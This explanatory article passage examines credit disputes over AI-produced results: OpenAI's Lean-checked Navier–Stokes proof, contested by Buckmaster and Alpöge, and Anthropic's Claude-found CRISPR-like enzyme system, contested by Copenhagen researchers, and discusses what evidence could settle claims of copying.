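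Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules. Anyone can run it without trusting OpenAI or understanding the argument. People still have to confirm that the theorem stated in Lean is the one they care about, but that statement is far shorter than the proof. Anthropic used the same kind of check for Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had long accepted based on a human proof. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) reports that dozens of agents under one researcher wrote a complete machine-checkable proof in 11 days.

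The proof checker Lean cannot verify where an idea came from. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on closely related problems, and Quanta Magazine reports that Buckmaster announced their results 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had rushed into a line of research it learned about from their work, and whether private material from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, could have played a part.

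OpenAI denies this. It says that it began on 1 September after hearing a rumour, and realized only later that the rumour concerned Buckmaster and Alpöge. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI may have solved a longstanding math problem with a million-dollar prize* adds that, according to OpenAI, the rumour was that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that OpenAI also says it never saw the unpublished work and that Buckmaster's recent prompts to Codex couldn't have influenced its model.

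Both accounts have some support. By OpenAI's own figures, its agents produced about 300 billion tokens, 130 billion of them on Navier–Stokes, which fits a general rumour about several problems better than a tip about one method. The close timing is evidence for a tip, as is OpenAI's acknowledgement that news connected with the two mathematicians prompted its effort. A useful hint can also be very short. The six words "Try it with an outside force" could save an enormous amount of searching but might leave no trace in the finished proof.

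Shared mistakes are often a good sign of copying, as with the models that give the same wrong answers to obscure questions. A correct proof is weaker evidence of copying, because people working independently can arrive at the same truth. The dispute therefore depends on messages, access logs, training records and testimony, many of which OpenAI holds. Part of it concerns a phone call on 6 September. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI wanted to leave Alpöge out of the credits, and that when he threatened to inform the media, the reply was "Why would you ruin your career?" Without a recording, outsiders have at least as much trouble checking the wording of that call as the manager has checking the supplier's promise.

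A dispute in biology followed the same course. In September Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, which bacteria use against viruses and biologists use to edit genes. Other researchers can look up the DNA sequences and test what the enzymes do in the laboratory. But Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the finding was essentially the same as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude.

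In CNN's report, *Anthropic's "Claude-led" CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026), Mestre doesn't allege deliberate copying and thinks it's more likely that people guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times in September that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team had no access to them. The instructions staff gave the agents would show how much people guided the search, but an outside reviewer would need Anthropic's permission to read them.
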